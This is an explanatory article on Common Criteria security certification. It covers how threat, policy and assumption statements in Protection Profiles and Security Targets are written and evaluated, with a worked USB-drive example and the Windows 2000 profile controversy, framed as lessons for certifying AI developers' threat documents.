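# Common Criteria threat documents and their independent evaluation, and what they teach about certifying AI threat models

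## What a Common Criteria certificate is and who produces it

The Common Criteria for Information Technology Security Evaluation (CC) is an international standard for checking the security of IT products such as firewalls, routers, operating systems, databases and smart cards. ISO and IEC publish it as ISO/IEC 15408. The governments of Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States developed it in the 1990s to replace their separate criteria, so that a company selling to several governments would need only one evaluation. A vendor writes down what its product protects and against whom, and an accredited laboratory examines the product against that document. A certification body, usually a government agency, then reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate.

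The scheme exists because buyers cannot check products' security themselves. A ministry that orders a thousand firewalls has no practical way to audit their firmware, and a bank cannot take a smart-card chip apart to see whether it leaks keys. Persson (2024), in *Introduction to Common Criteria for developers, evaluators and certifiers*, reproduces the standard's explanation that many owners of valuable assets lack the expertise or resources to judge security controls and do not always want to take the developer's word. An owner who has to defend a purchase needs to show that the controls are sufficient, meaning they counter the threats if they work as described, and correct, meaning they do work as described. Both judgements start from a list of threats, so if the list leaves out an attack, the controls can be sufficient and correct and the owner can still lose data to that attack.

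### The people and the documents

The vendor makes the product, hires the laboratory and supplies most of the evidence. The laboratory is normally a commercial company with national accreditation. The certification body oversees the laboratory and signs the result. This body is the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP) in the United States and the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) in Germany. The buyer is often a government department, and sometimes it must buy certified products. According to *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a former laboratory evaluator's survey of how evaluations go wrong, NIAP certification is required for products bought for US national security systems.

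Government agencies, or technical communities made up of vendors, laboratories and agencies, write the reusable threat and requirement documents for each type of product before any particular product arrives for evaluation. In March 2026, the Common Criteria Users Forum listed nine such communities, including ones for network equipment, biometrics, USB devices and databases (CCUF, 2026).

Four documents carry the evaluation:

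| Document | Author | Content | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection Profile | Government agency or technical community | Threats and requirements for a type of product | Yes |
| Security Target | Vendor, or a consultant for the vendor | Threats, requirements and boundary for one product | Yes, sometimes in trimmed form |
| Evaluation technical report | Laboratory | Every verdict, with the evidence for it | No |
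| Certification report | Certification body | Summary of the evaluation and advice on secure use | Yes |

Suppose a company wants to sell a network switch to a US defence agency. It picks the Protection Profile for network devices and, if it is careful, compares the switch with every requirement in it, since a missing feature can mean waiting months for new firmware. It signs a contract with a laboratory and drafts a Security Target, which names the exact version and defines the target of evaluation, the part of the product that the laboratory will examine. NIAP oversees the work from there. The evaluators check the Security Target and follow the vendor's setup guide to put the switch in its evaluated configuration, the exact version and settings to which the certificate will apply. To test it, they might offer the switch one encryption method at a time and watch the network traffic to see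 which ones it accepts. If the Security Target lists twelve methods and the switch supports nine, testing of that requirement stops until the vendor amends the document or the product. The evaluators also look for exploitable vulnerabilities, and they record each verdict in the evaluation technical report. NIAP's reviewers read the report and send back questions. Once they are satisfied with the answers, NIAP issues the certificate and posts it with the Security Target and the certification report. *US NIAP Overview* (Rolf, 2025), a set of slides from March 2025 by NIAP's then director, gives the same sequence, and the testing details come from Patel.

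The buyer of the switch sees only part of this record. Only the laboratory, the vendor and the certification body see the laboratory's full reasoning, so an outsider who doubts a verdict cannot check the evidence behind it.

### Assurance levels and exact conformance

An evaluation assurance level, or EAL, is one of seven predefined packages of assurance requirements, which specify what the evaluator must examine. A higher number means a broader and deeper examination, but it does not mean the product is more secure, because a vendor can claim very little and have the laboratory check those claims thoroughly.

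In the table of requirements that Persson reprints, evidence about the implementation itself, such as source code, first enters at EAL4. That is the highest level that a vendor is likely to be able to retrofit economically to an existing product line. The vulnerability analysis is the same at EAL2 and EAL3, so a buyer who insists on EAL3 gets more paperwork on design and development but no stronger attack testing. EAL1 leaves out the check on the security problem definition, the section that lists the threats, policies and assumptions, so a product can hold a certificate even though nobody had to examine its threat list as such. A plus sign, as in EAL4+, means that the vendor has added requirements to the package.

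Exact conformance is a different way to make evaluations comparable. It requires a Security Target to include everything its Protection Profile prescribes and to add only what the profile permits. Every firewall in the category then faces the same requirements, and the vendor can no longer shape the claim around its product's strengths.

The US scheme has replaced EALs with exact conformance to a Protection Profile, but European smart-card makers still use levels, and the public record mixes the two. The US scheme certified a Juniper network switch on 1 June 2026, and sec-certs' *Common Criteria*, a research database with 6,995 certificate records in September 2026, files it under EAL1. Also on 1 June, a certification body in France certified a smart-card application at EAL4+ under the European Union's common scheme. Comparing these numbers doesn't show which product is harder to break, because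 the switch was checked against a shared Protection Profile, while the smart-card application was evaluated at a particular assurance level.

### What the certificate covers

Patel writes that a certificate means an accredited laboratory examined this version of the product, in this configuration, against the requirements in its Security Target, using the standard methodology, and a national scheme reviewed the work. He regards every word of that definition as essential. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Certified products* gives much the same definition and adds that a certificate must come with its certification report and Security Target. Without those two documents, a buyer cannot know what the laboratory examined.

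The certification body does not assert that the product is free of vulnerabilities. The certificate does not cover the next software release or features outside the boundary in the Security Target, even if customers use those features most. If an administrator changes the settings from the evaluated configuration, the certificate no longer applies to that device. The vendor can also assign a function to the operational environment, meaning the people, premises and other software around the product. If the Security Target assigns user logins to the customer's directory server, the laboratory assumes the logins are secure and does not test them.

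Other limits come from the standard itself. The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) is the agreement under which countries accept each other's certificates. The general model that opens its *Common Criteria for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) excludes the mathematical quality of cryptographic algorithms and most organisational measures, such as staff vetting. It also excludes the decision to switch a system on in a real organisation, which is a separate approval with the certificate as one input. The CCRA warns that the standard is flexible enough to produce "meaningless evaluation results" if someone uses it with the wrong methods, properties or products, and it advises purchasers to check what the laboratory evaluated and how. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, in *Common Criteria*, likewise advises buyers not to judge risk on the evaluation alone, but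 also to consider the vendor's reputation, reliability and country of origin.

### Editions and transition dates

Certification bodies currently use CC:2022, which the CCRA published in November 2022. It has five parts: the general model, a catalogue of functional requirements (what a product must do), a catalogue of assurance requirements (what the evaluator must examine), a framework for writing evaluation methods, and the predefined packages, including the EALs. A companion volume, the Common Evaluation Methodology, divides the evaluator's job into numbered checks called work units. The 2022 edition also moved exact conformance from an addendum into the standard itself.

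A newer edition exists, but the recognition arrangement has not adopted it. In April 2026 ISO/IEC (2026) released a second edition of Part 5, free of charge, and in May ISO/IEC (2026) followed with the fifth edition of Part 1. Users had pressed for the revision, and in March CCUF complained that anyone applying CC:2022 also had to consult a 263-page errata document. Yet on 23 October 2026 the newest text in CCRA's *Publications* was still CC:2022 Release 1, with its errata mandatory. Copyright may be one reason. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *WG3 Liaison Statement to CCUF Nurnberg March 2026* (2026), the ISO working group was then discussing the wording on copyright between ISO and the CCRA, and had referred the question to its parent committee. Copyright matters here because people who write Protection Profiles and Security Targets copy requirements from the standard word for word.

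The move away from the previous version, 3.1, is also unfinished. CCRA's *Transition Policy to CC:2022 and CEM:2022* (2023) set these dates:

- Vendors could begin ordinary first-time evaluations under version 3.1 until 30 June 2024.
- For products that follow an exact-conformance Protection Profile, the cut-off was 31 December 2025.
- A Security Target written to CC:2022 may rely on a version 3.1 Protection Profile until 31 December 2027.
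- Re-evaluation of a product certified under version 3.1 may start up to two years after its first certificate.

At least one country has already postponed the second of these dates. JISEC's *CC/CEM*, last updated in April 2026, explains that the technical communities were late in converting their profiles, so the Japanese scheme still accepts version 3.1 applications against those profiles until six months after each replacement is published. A certificate issued in late 2026 may therefore be based on the 2017 version of the criteria.

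### Who recognises whose certificates

The recognition arrangement dates from 1998. In January 2026, CCRA listed 18 members that issue certificates, including the United States, Germany, France, Japan, India and South Korea, and 18 that only accept them. Cyprus brought the total to 36 when it joined in August 2025, according to CCRA's *News and Events*. The total may be higher by now, since the organisers of the annual Common Criteria conference scheduled a signing ceremony for new members on 29 September 2026.

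The United Kingdom, one of the standard's original developers, stopped issuing certificates in 2019. Its National Cyber Security Centre judged that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to security as a whole, and cited weak demand from British buyers and developers. The UK still recognises certificates issued elsewhere.

CCRA's *Certified Products* sets out the limits on recognition. Members recognise evaluations up to EAL4 if the product follows a collaborative Protection Profile, meaning one written by an international technical community with the arrangement's endorsement. Otherwise they recognise only EAL1 and EAL2, plus requirements on how the vendor fixes flaws. A certificate at EAL3 or above without a collaborative profile counts as EAL2 abroad. For example, the vendor of a smart card certified at EAL5+ in France may have paid for several levels of scrutiny that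 a buyer's government in Asia or North America need not recognise.

In the European Union, a common scheme, the EUCC, has replaced the national ones and has its own rules on laboratories and patches. The first certification bodies were accredited for it in March 2025, and France issued the first certificates that April. The Dutch scheme set its last day for applications at 27 February 2025 and its last day for certificates a year later, according to TrustCB's *EUCC and CCv3.1 FAQ*. No national scheme in the EU has been allowed to issue new certificates since the start of March 2026, according to *One year of EUCC* by atsec, a company that runs both laboratories and a certification body. The CCRA adopted a policy on coexistence with the EUCC in March 2025. More change is likely, since the *2026 European Cybersecurity Certification Conference*, held in April by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity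 agency, had a session on its programme about a planned revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act and its certification framework.

### Why AI assessment looks to this scheme

Developers of the most capable AI models now publish AI threat documents, which describe who could cause what harm with or through a model and what the developer assumes in judging the risk. Readers of these documents are in the same position as the ministry with its firewalls. They cannot inspect the model or the internal tests, so they ask outside evaluators to vouch for what the developer wrote. The Common Criteria offers relevant experience, because its laboratories have spent more than two decades checking threat statements that an interested party wrote and paid to have checked. The Common Criteria community is also starting to work on AI. The ISO working group has one project to extend the standard to AI functions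 (ISO/IEC 26160) and another to score the difficulty of attacks on image recognition (ISO/IEC 25959). The autumn 2026 programme of ICCC, the annual conference, included a talk on a Protection Profile for AI. These efforts mostly concern AI as a component of a product under evaluation, whereas a developer's threat document covers a model that may change every few weeks and that customers use over the internet. The working group is still studying whether AI and cloud services can count as a target of evaluation.

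## Writing the threats, policies and assumptions

A Protection Profile or a Security Target starts from the security problem definition, which lists threats, organisational security policies and assumptions. The rest of the document argues that a product with certain features solves that problem, and the laboratory checks the product against the argument. CCRA leaves the definition almost entirely to the author. Its general model treats the list as "axiomatic", meaning that the standard has no rules on how the author arrives at it. A note in the same clause warns that the usefulness of an evaluation depends strongly on the quality of this section, and that it is often worth spending significant resources on it.

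The general model refers authors to TR 15446, a guide to producing both kinds of document, which ISO/IEC (2017) published in its third edition. The author first collects sources of information and writes down what they show as an informal security requirement. The author then chooses a threat analysis method, identifies the participants and applies the method. Policies come next, then assumptions, then a final review of the whole definition. ISO/IEC (2008) had already put these steps in this order in the draft second edition it sent to ballot. The order is useful because an author who starts with the assumptions can use them to rule out awkward attacks before anyone has listed them.

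The guide is only advice, and the standard prevails where the two conflict. It predates CC:2022 and addresses version 3.1. ISO/IEC recommends that readers who are not security experts study published documents for similar products and consider specialist help. That is sensible, but an author who starts from someone else's list may also copy its omissions.

### Threats

A threat is an adverse action that a threat agent performs on an asset. The author must identify the assets, the things the owner values, before asking who could damage them. *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the standard and its use, counts hardware, software, data and transmission links as assets. An adverse action harms a property that gives the asset its value. For a payroll file, that property might be confidentiality, if a rival reads the file, or accuracy,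 if an employee changes a salary.

The agent can be a person, a group, a computer process or even an accident. Authors can also describe its expertise, resources, opportunity and motivation. One of CCRA's examples is a hacker with substantial expertise and standard equipment who is paid to remotely copy confidential files from a company network. These details affect which defences are needed. A control that stops a curious colleague may not stop a paid specialist, and a remote attacker cannot open the server's casing. The attributes should also match the depth of the laboratory's work. One example of inconsistency in the general model is a document that names a very capable agent but asks for little or no vulnerability analysis.

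ND iTC's *collaborative Protection Profile for Network Devices* (2025), the current profile (version 4.0) for routers, switches, firewalls and similar equipment, lists eight threats. In the first, T.UNAUTHORISED_ADMINISTRATOR_ACCESS, threat agents try to gain administrator access to the device. They might pose as an administrator to the device, pose as the device to an administrator, replay a recorded session or insert themselves between the two. An agent who succeeds can undermine the device and the network around it. The other seven threats are weak cryptography, badly protected communication channels, weak authentication at either end of a channel, tampered updates, activity that no administrator notices, stolen credentials, and security functions that have failed.

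These entries describe attackers' actions in detail but refer to the attackers only as "threat agents", "attackers" or "an external, unauthorised entity". They don't give anyone's expertise, equipment or motive, so a reader has to infer the attacker's strength from the assurance requirements. Some entries also describe a missing defence more than an attack. In T.UNTRUSTED_COMMUNICATION_CHANNELS, agents target devices that do not use standardised secure tunnelling protocols, which comes close to writing the solution into the problem. A threat list written this way fits the requirements neatly but gives little independent reason to think that they are the right ones.

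### Policies

An organisational security policy is a rule that the product or its environment must follow, whatever the threats. The organisation that runs the environment, a legislator or a regulator can impose it. In one of CCRA's examples, every product the government uses must conform to the national standard for password generation and encryption. Sun and colleagues give the example of a rule that audit logs be archived every seven days.

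Neither rule mentions an attacker, so the standard puts such rules in a separate category, policies. A ministry may insist on a nationally approved encryption algorithm even though a foreign one would resist the same attacks equally well. No threat could justify choosing one algorithm over the other, and the standard only allows requirements that address some part of the security problem, so the policy has to justify this one.

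The network device profile has a single policy, P.ACCESS_BANNER, which requires the device to display a banner with restrictions of use, legal agreements or similar information, to which administrators consent by accessing the device. The banner does not stop intruders, and the only reason to include it is that an organisation wants it. A profile can omit either threats or policies, and any profile can omit assumptions.

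### Assumptions

An assumption is a statement about the operational environment that evaluators take as true. It may concern the premises (the product stands in a locked room), the people (users will not write down their passwords) or the connections (nobody will attach the product to an untrusted network). If a buyer's environment does not meet the assumptions, the product may not be able to provide all its security functions.

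Authors may never make an assumption about the behaviour of the evaluated product, because evaluators do not test assumptions. Their job is to test the vendor's claims about the product. If a vendor could write "we assume that nobody can bypass the login", the laboratory would have to accept a statement that the buyer wants it to check.

The rule is only as strong as the boundary around the product, which the author draws. Persson advises authors to be pragmatic about it. The security functions have to lie inside, or the evaluation means little, but the vendor also has to be able to hand over evidence, such as source code, for what is inside. If a vendor can't get that evidence for a third-party component, CCRA places the component in the environment and requires an objective stating that it works as intended there. The laboratory then presumes that the component works without examining it.

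Virtual network devices show the same software on both sides of the line. A virtual router runs on a virtualisation system, the software that lets several virtual machines share one computer. ND iTC gives vendors two options:

- In the first, the virtualisation system belongs to the environment. The profile then has four assumptions for it: its administrators are trustworthy, they update it regularly, it isolates the virtual machines from each other, and its configuration is correct.
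- In the second, the virtualisation system belongs to the target of evaluation and must satisfy the relevant functional requirements. The laboratory must test the router on every virtualisation system and hardware platform that the vendor claims, unless the vendor can argue that they are equivalent.

A flaw in the isolation would hurt the customer equally in both cases, but the laboratory would be responsible for looking for it only in the second.

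The profile has twelve assumptions, seven of which apply to every device. Under A.PHYSICAL_PROTECTION, nobody attacks the device physically, so the profile has no requirements on tamper resistance. Under A.TRUSTED_ADMINISTRATOR, administrators are competent and mean no harm, and the device need not withstand one who tries to compromise it. The device must protect its updates against an attacker who supplies a compromised one, which is the threat T.UPDATE_COMPROMISE, but it need do nothing about an administrator who never installs genuine updates, because that violates the assumption A.REGULAR_UPDATES.

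Two of the entries fit the definition badly. A.LIMITED_FUNCTIONALITY opens by assuming that the device's core function is networking, which is a statement about the product. The ND iTC connects it to the environment by adding that administrators will not install unrelated software, even where the device allows it. A.NO_THRU_TRAFFIC_PROTECTION is a limit on scope, since the device protects the data it sends and receives itself but gives no assurance about traffic that passes through it. Most buyers own a switch to pass traffic along, so this assumption matters more to them than most of the threats do.

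A vendor that claims conformance to a profile cannot require more of the buyer's environment than the profile does. Under the looser types of conformance, its Security Target must require at least as much of the product as the profile does, and may turn an assumption from the profile into an objective for the product. Exact conformance removes most of that freedom. For example, the maker of a tamper-resistant switch cannot have the tamper resistance evaluated under the network device profile, because the profile contains no requirement for it.

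CCRA notes that evaluating the document helps to detect unrealistic assumptions. CCRA also prohibits misleading descriptions of a product's type, such as calling something a "firewall" when it is secure only if everyone who can connect through it is benign.

### From the problem to the requirements

Once the list is complete, the author writes security objectives, which are short, plain-language statements of what has to be achieved. Some apply to the product, such as keeping confidential all files that it exchanges with a server. Others apply to its environment, such as training users before they start work or allowing only administrators physical access.

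The author then traces the objectives to entries in the security problem definition, usually in a table. Every objective must trace to at least one threat, policy or assumption, and each threat, policy and assumption must have at least one objective tracing to it. These rules prevent unnecessary objectives and unaddressed entries. Objectives for the product may trace to threats and policies but never to assumptions, because only the environment can make an assumption true.

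A complete table does not show that the solution works, so the author must also justify each link by arguing that achieving the objectives listed for a threat would counter it. This justification can be very brief. In CCRA's own example, the threat is that an agent reads confidential information in transit between A and B, and the objective is that the product keeps all information transmitted between A and B confidential. The whole justification is that the objective directly counters the threat. When an objective nearly restates the threat, there is little left to argue, so the reader learns little from the justification.

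"Countered" also has a wider meaning than a buyer might expect. A control counters a threat if it removes the threat, sufficiently diminishes it or mitigates its effects. Making an attack require more expertise counts, and so do backups, timely detection and insurance.

Next the author translates the objectives for the product into functional requirements. These come from the standard's catalogue, where each component has a code and fixed wording, often with blanks to fill in. The component FIA_AFL.1, for example, requires a product to detect a certain number of failed logins and then respond, and the author supplies the number and the response. Fixed wording makes the claim precise enough to test and lets a buyer compare two products whose vendors describe their objectives differently. Many components also depend on others, which makes it harder for an author to forget a necessary one. If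 the catalogue has nothing suitable, the author may define a new component in the same style. Objectives for the environment stay in ordinary language because nobody will evaluate them.

A shortcut called direct rationale drops the objectives for the product but keeps those for the environment, and links the functional requirements straight to the threats and policies. ND iTC uses this form and lists the requirements under each threat. The list under T.UNAUTHORISED_ADMINISTRATOR_ACCESS includes requirements for authenticating administrators, locking or ending their sessions, and securing the channel they use for remote access. It also includes FIA_AFL.1 if administrators log in remotely with passwords. Direct rationale shortens the document and gives evaluators one less set of links to follow, but readers who don't know the codes lose the plain statement of what the product is supposed to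 achieve.

The shortcut also makes it easier to write a thin argument. Under T.UPDATE_COMPROMISE, the rationale consists mostly of pointers to the requirements for protecting and managing updates. It does not explain why those requirements together are enough to defeat someone who offers the device a compromised update.

### The standard's closing conditional

CCRA concludes that if the evaluation satisfies every functional and assurance requirement, and the environment achieves every objective the document sets for it, a buyer can be confident that the security problem "as defined in ASE_SPD" is solved. ASE_SPD is the standard's code for the part of the evaluation that covers the security problem definition. Solving the problem means countering the threats, enforcing the policies and upholding the assumptions.

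The laboratory assesses the first condition by checking whether the product meets its functional requirements and whether the evidence meets the assurance requirements. The evaluation does not establish the second. The vendor's guidance must tell the buyer about the objectives for the environment, and evaluators check that guidance, but the buyer is responsible for achieving the objectives. If a network administrator leaves a certified switch in an unlocked corridor, the second condition is false, and the statement gives no assurance about that switch.

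The words "as defined" also limit the statement to the listed problem, so it stays true even when a buyer suffers an attack that the author left out. Whether anyone checks that the list is complete depends on how the document is evaluated.

### A worked example: an encrypted USB drive

In this invented example, a company wants to certify a USB drive for office workers who carry files between sites. The drive encrypts whatever the owner saves on it. It generates a random six-digit PIN when the owner first sets it up. To unlock the files, the owner types the PIN on the host computer (the one the drive is plugged into). After ten wrong tries, the drive locks permanently.

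The asset is the set of files on the drive, and the property worth protecting is their confidentiality. Leaving out availability is a choice. Anyone who borrows the drive for a minute can enter ten wrong PINs and put the files beyond the owner's reach, so the lock that protects one property endangers another. The author decides that owners keep copies elsewhere and writes three entries:

- **Threat, T.FINDER.** A person who finds the lost drive reads the files on it. The finder has no special expertise, owns an ordinary computer, can keep the drive indefinitely and acts out of curiosity or in the hope of selling the files.
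- **Policy, P.CRYPTO.** The drive must encrypt files with an algorithm that the national authority has approved.
- **Assumption, A.CLEAN_HOST.** The host computer is free of malware.

The network device profile's assumption about physical protection would be useless here, since people lose USB drives and the threat begins when a stranger is holding one. The tracing looks like this:

| Entry | Objective | Functional requirement |
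|---|---|---|
| T.FINDER | O.PIN: the drive releases no file until the user enters the correct PIN, and locks after ten wrong tries | FIA_UAU.2 (authenticate each user before any other action); FIA_AFL.1 (respond to failed attempts) |
| T.FINDER and P.CRYPTO | O.ENCRYPT: the drive stores files only in encrypted form, using an approved algorithm | FCS_COP.1 (cryptographic operation) |
| A.CLEAN_HOST | OE.HOST: the owner's organisation keeps host computers free of malware | None, because this belongs to the environment |

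The table satisfies the tracing rules, but the author still has to justify the links. Someone who finds the drive can guess the PIN, or can try to open the case and read the memory chip directly. O.PIN deals with guessing. O.ENCRYPT deals with reading the chip, provided the drive does not keep its key in readable form beside the files. The real document would therefore also need a requirement to protect the key, like the one in the network device profile.

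How well O.PIN deals with guessing is a matter of arithmetic. Six digits give 1,000,000 possible PINs. The drive picked one at random, so each of the finder's ten guesses is equally likely to be right, and the chance that one of them succeeds is

10 / 1,000,000 = 1 / 100,000, or 0.001%.

The lock provides most of the protection. Without it, a finder whose program tried one PIN a second would get through every possibility in less than twelve days. With it, a company that loses 1,000 drives, each to a finder who uses up all ten guesses, has about a 1% chance that at least one of them opens. The lock diminishes the threat but does not remove it, and the standard sets no figure for how much is sufficient. If the vendor had allowed 10,000 tries, the finder's chance would be 1 in 100, but the tracing would be the same, and a reader would have to look at the number in FIA_AFL.1 to see the difference.

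The calculation also depends on the PIN being random. If the owner instead chose a date written as day, month and year, a finder who suspected this would have a chance of about 1 in 3,650, because a century has about 36,500 dates. A finder who knew the owner's birthday might need only one try. The vendor could prevent this by making the drive generate the PIN, as it does here, and the laboratory would then test that function. The vendor could more easily add a second assumption, that owners choose unpredictable PINs, but nobody would test it. The network device profile combines both approaches for administrators' passwords. It sets requirements for length and available characters, and assumes that administrators make sure the passwords are strong. The laboratory's attack testing would cover whether a more skilled finder could reset the counter or extract the key.

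Suppose a customer objects to A.CLEAN_HOST because its staff use the drive on computers in hotels and at clients' offices. If the author deletes the assumption, OE.HOST no longer traces to anything and must be deleted too. A new threat replaces the assumption: malware on the host computer records the PIN as the owner types it, or copies the files while the drive is unlocked. The 1 in 100,000 figure no longer means much, since a thief with the recorded PIN can open the drive at the first attempt.

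To counter the recording of the PIN, the vendor has to move PIN entry from the host computer to a keypad on the drive. This takes firmware to read the keypad and a new functional requirement for a path between the user and the drive that the host computer cannot observe. The vendor pays for the redesign, the extra parts in every unit and the laboratory's time to examine them. The keypad still does not prevent copying, because when the owner opens a file on the host computer, malware there can read it too. No requirement on this drive can prevent that, so the author must rely on a narrower assumption about the environment, that owners open sensitive files only on computers they have reason to trust. The customer gets a better drive at a higher price, but its staff still can't safely open those files on the hotel's computer.

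## Deciding who writes the threat statement

In the USB example, the vendor wrote the assumption about clean host computers and dropped it only when a customer objected. If the customer's government had written the threats in advance, the vendor would have known about the keypad before designing the drive, or would have stayed out of that market. The standard allows both arrangements. In either case, an evaluator can object to a poor threat statement but does not write it. CCRA expects a developer to sponsor the Security Target for its own product, and names three typical sponsors for a Protection Profile: a technical community seeking consensus, one or more developers who want a minimum baseline for their type of product, and a government or large company specifying what it intends to buy.

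In practice the author is a vendor working alone, a government, an industry association, or an international technical community.

### From the Orange Book to Protection Profiles

The US government wrote its first criteria alone. The Department of Defense's Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, usually called the Orange Book, sorted computer systems into classes. Each class set the security features a system needed and how deeply it was examined. In the December 1985 edition, class C2 was for systems that identify each user, let users decide who may open their files, and keep an audit log. Class B1 added access rules that users cannot override. A companion volume, the Yellow Book, matched the classes to environments by risk, so a buyer could look up which class to ask for.

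*Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues, 2019) traces these early security standards to the spread of time-sharing, in which many people used one computer at once. A government with classified files on shared machines needed to keep those files from users without clearance. Vendors had to solve that problem whether or not their other customers had it.

France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom took the opposite approach in 1990 with the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC). The sponsor of an evaluation chose the security features and described them in a Security Target, which the evaluators had to approve before they examined the product. This let makers of unusual products have them evaluated, such as a product that authenticated its users but kept nothing confidential. The levels, E0 to E6, measured only the depth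 of the examination. Buyers could no longer look up the level they needed in a table, because two products at the same level could address quite different problems.

The North American and European governments then spent five years merging their criteria, according to NIST (1998), the US standards agency. The resulting Common Criteria kept the Security Target and added the Protection Profile, so that buyers could state a problem once and ask every vendor to solve it. Few buyers did so at first. Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, a blog post defending the standard, observed that profiles had not caught on as their designers expected, with smart cards an exception. Profiles were optional and took a lot of time and effort from groups independent of the vendors. A US policy of January 2000 changed the incentives by requiring evaluation for products that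 handle national security information, and the government offered vendors a set of profiles to claim.

### A vendor writing alone

A vendor knows its own product better than any committee does, and it can start writing the threat statement at once. For a new type of product, there may be no profile to claim. Jarvis argues that buyers lose little when the vendor writes the statement, because the Security Target is public and its requirements have standard codes. A buyer who cares about access control can look up the access control codes and see what the vendor claims. That works for a buyer with the time and expertise to check every product on a shortlist.

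The drawback is that a vendor gains from claiming little, because a smaller claim needs less evidence and gives the laboratory fewer chances to find a fault. Ray Potter, who had run a large vendor's certification programme, wrote in a comment on *Microsoft Windows Receives EAL 4+ Certification* (Schneier, 2005) that without a profile the vendor can write the Security Target however it wants, although customers sometimes suggest items for it.

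The usual way to claim less is to move a function into the operational environment. Suppose a firewall keeps its logs badly, and an intruder who gets in can erase them. The vendor could fix the storage. It could also do the following:

1. Draw the boundary of the target of evaluation so that logs are kept on a separate server outside it.
2. Add an assumption that the server is secure.
3. Add an objective for the environment, under which the customer must protect the server.
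4. Trace the objective to the assumption, which completes the table.

For logging, the laboratory now checks only that the firewall sends its log records to the server. Nobody has examined whether an intruder can erase the records, yet the document follows the rules and the customer has, on paper, accepted the job of protecting the records.

CCRA gives respectable reasons for leaving some protections to a product's environment. A laboratory cannot inspect every customer's premises, checking everything may cost too much, and another evaluation may already have covered a component. In one of its examples, an operating system needs protection from an untrusted network, and the customer can buy an evaluated firewall to provide it. Patel accepts that each delegation may be reasonable but warns that enough of them "hollow the evaluation out". He blames marketing departments, which want to certify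 as much as possible, and consultants, who look for the smallest claim a laboratory can evaluate.

Certification bodies sometimes object to the boundary a vendor proposes. Patel found a published Security Target whose revision history records that the vendor expanded the boundary in response to the certifier's comments. In another, the vendor removed requirements in one revision and added components in a later one. These histories show that the boundary is negotiable, but a buyer who reads only the final version will not see what the vendor first tried to leave out.

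### A government profile: Windows 2000 and the non-hostile user

A government has less reason than a vendor to make generous assumptions, because it has no product to sell. But a government did make them in the best-known case of a threat statement that suited the product better than it described real conditions.

The US National Security Agency's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999) for general-purpose operating systems rewrote class C2 of the Orange Book in Common Criteria vocabulary. The agency intended it for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needed protection against inadvertent or casual attempts to breach security. The agency stated that the profile was unsuitable against determined, well-funded attackers and did not fully address malicious developers or administrators.

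The threats section lists no threats. NSA instead derived the objectives from three policies, which it took from a Defense Department manual: only authorised people may use the system, they may reach only the information they need to know, and they must answer for what they do. Seven assumptions follow, including that users cooperate in a benign environment (A.COOP) and that administrators are neither careless nor hostile (A.NO_EVIL_ADM). The most demanding, A.PEER, is that every other system the computer communicates with is under the same management and security policy. An office computer that exchanges email with another company does not meet it. The assumptions suit a shared machine in a guarded building, but NSA also described conforming products as suitable for commercial use.

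Microsoft sponsored an evaluation of Windows 2000, with Service Pack 3 and one patch, against this profile plus some additional requirements. The product received an EAL4 certificate in October 2002. In its press release headline, Microsoft claimed the highest level of evaluation for the "Broadest Set of Real-World Scenarios". Peter Gutmann posted the headline to a cryptography mailing list, and Miller (2002) replied in *Windows 2000 declared secure* with a link to an essay by Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University who was building his own research operating system.

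Shapiro's first argument in *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* was about the profile. An assurance level expresses confidence that a product meets a set of requirements, and is useless to a buyer who doesn't know what they are. If a buyer needs software that paints the screen black, a thorough evaluation of software that reliably paints it red is no help. Shapiro translated the profile's stated limits into advice that began "Don't hook this to the Internet, don't run e-mail". He also conceded that it was the most complete operating-system profile available, and that commercial Unix-based systems did no better on the requirements.

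The second argument was that EAL4 is mostly paperwork. Shapiro wrote that evaluators at this level need not examine the software at all and inspect essentially none of the code. Jarvis showed that this was wrong, because the evaluation methodology required them to analyse a subset of the implementation, take a larger sample if the first raised concerns, and search for vulnerabilities themselves. However, they chose the size of the first sample, and they had to show resistance only to attackers with low attack potential.

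The two men hardly disagreed about the profile. Jarvis accepted that its requirements, which he noted dated from 1985, could not protect a computer on the internet. He asked who had ever claimed they could, and said he hoped Microsoft hadn't. The headline about real-world scenarios came close to making that claim. MCPmag's *Security Advisor* (2003) gave Windows administrators a more modest reading, that the product has the security features its maker advertises and that a customer can configure it to meet the profile.

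The profile describes its environment as one of moderate risk. In a message to the mailing list, *Windows 2000 declared secure*, Shapiro (2002) advised readers to take "moderate" as "low", because the term became standard before people routinely connected computers to the internet. He also wondered how anyone could properly have issued an EAL4 result against a profile that requires only EAL3. The answer is probably that the level in a profile is a minimum. Under the current rules for strict conformance, a Security Target may claim stronger assurance requirements than its profile. Evaluators then examine the same functional requirements more closely. In his essay, Shapiro had described the result as strong confidence that the product meets an inadequate set of requirements.

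Microsoft used the same profile again for Windows XP and Windows Server 2003, which received EAL4+ certificates in December 2005. Schneier, a cryptographer and security writer, asked whether this proved that EAL4+ isn't worth much. TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005) replied in effect that the profile matters more than the level. Potter defended Microsoft, arguing that many government customers demanded conformance to this profile and that a vendor should not be blamed for meeting its customers' requirements.

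Potter's defence is fair, and it shifts the responsibility to the buyers. The government had written a weak problem statement and then made certification against it a condition of sale. A stricter profile, which replaced class B1, was available, but according to Jarvis, Microsoft could not have hoped to meet it. An author who asks for more than the main products can deliver may end up with a profile that nobody claims, and the standard increases this risk by prohibiting partial conformance. Under the CCRA, authors are responsible for keeping a profile from being too onerous.

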